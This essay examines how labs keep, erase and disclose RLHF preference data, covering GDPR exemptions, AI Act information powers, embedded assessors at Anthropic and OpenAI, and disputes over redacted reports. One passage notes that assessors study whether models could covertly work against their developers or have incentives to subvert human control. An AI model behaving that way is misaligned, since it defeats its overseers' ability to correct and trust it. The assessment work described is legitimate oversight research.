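Suppose an annotator who gave 6,000 labels asks a lab to erase them. The lab could delete the rows, but its file would then no longer match the one that trained the model. It could instead keep the choices and remove every link to the annotator, but then nobody could check whether one person had made them all. Removing the links would satisfy the law only if the labels were then anonymous, which is doubtful if the annotator also wrote the prompts. Either way, the lab could still record the number of labels affected, the date and the reason.

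The GDPR has an exemption that seems to fit this problem. Organisations may store personal data longer for "archiving purposes in the public interest", and may refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair that purpose. They still need safeguards, such as replacing names with codes.

A private lab would very probably fail to qualify. One of the GDPR's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting the rules, describes qualifying archives as public or private bodies with a legal obligation to acquire, preserve, appraise, arrange, describe and provide access to records of lasting public value. No law imposes this obligation on AI companies, and they don't give the public access to their records. A lab that hired archivists and adopted an exemplary appraisal policy would still lack the legal duty.

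The lab might instead deposit its records with a national or university archive that has one. The GDPR treats archiving in the public interest as compatible with the data's original purpose, so the transfer need not be unlawful just because the lab collected the labels to train a model. The lab would still need an archive willing to take the records and someone to pay for the arrangement.

The GDPR's exemption for scientific research is more promising for the lab itself. It covers technological development and privately funded work, so a lab that was actually studying how annotators' standards drift could probably use it. Keeping every label in case of a future audit is much harder to justify as research. The GDPR also has an exemption for legal claims, but litigants choose what to preserve for their own reasons, as the order covering ChatGPT's logs showed.

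Instructions, filter rules and counts of removed labels contain hardly any personal data, so a lab has little reason to delete them under the GDPR. The law is mainly an obstacle when an auditor wants to trace one annotator's work through the data.

### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, and can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

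The AI Office's power to demand further information is broad enough to cover annotators' instructions and even the labels. Under the code, the Office must state the purpose of a request, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and keep trade secrets confidential. It cannot obtain labels that the lab has already deleted, and no rule in the Act on general-purpose models requires the lab to keep them.

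### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026 two companies began to admit outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

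A month later OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms at length. Assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, and "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. Neither company's announcement mentions preference data as a subject for assessment, but some of the access comes close to it:

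| Assessor | Subject | Access closest to preference data |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to share information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Relevant training data and records of changes made during training |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of what the model did during training |
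| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unspecified |

Apollo Research is the outside assessor best placed to ask for preference data. The first of the four topics in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. If a reward model contributed to that incentive, Apollo would have a reason to ask for the preference pairs used to train it. A training transcript alone would help less, since it might show that an answer got a high score but not whose choices had trained the reward model to score it that way.

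Employees could explain much of this, but the assessors' contact with them is restricted. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access would matter a good deal for preference data, since a lab may advise its annotators there, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF.

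OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its terms do not provide this. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is welcome because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

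Assessors also have little time. Apollo has six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, no longer than the small labelling contract that Lambert gives as typical. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. An assessor who can publish refusals could usefully request the annotators' instructions, because even a refusal would be informative.

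### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, including information about training, because it is commercially sensitive. Labs also have to protect annotators' privacy, and vendors' contracts often forbid publication.

Labs have a plausible commercial reason to keep recent preference data secret. A competitor with a lab's current instructions could see which behaviours the lab rewards and how it settles hard cases, without paying for the failed early batches. This reason is weaker for old data, which is worth less for training. A lab could publish each set of instructions two years after replacing it, much as an archive opens files when a closure period ends. That would be too late for an auditor trying to prevent harm from a current model, but it would still help one explain a retired model.

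The risk of misuse justifies less secrecy here. A lab has good reason to withhold dangerous details in red-teaming prompts, but the number of labels it rejected in a given week is unlikely to help anyone cause harm.

### What confidential access can replace

Confidential access suits questions that involve individuals, much as supervised access does in an archive. It could also reveal whether a lab has kept these records at all, which outsiders can only guess.

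When a company can redact an assessor's evidence, readers have to trust the assessor. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

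Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the redacted material could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for it by 11 December.

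His argument is strong, since competitors would see a confidential copy for Parliament only if it leaked. A preference audit could have the same problem. If an assessor reported that a lab's annotators were "broadly consistent" and the lab redacted the agreement rates, a reader could not tell whether the rate was 63%, as in HH-RLHF, or 90%.

Confidential access also limits who can ask questions. Nobody had asked Argilla's staff to look for errors in UltraFeedback, and the auditors of HH-RLHF chose their own topic. An embedded assessor works on an agreed subject for an agreed time, and may never see the data that contains an error. Transluce, which has reason to value its own access, writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency".
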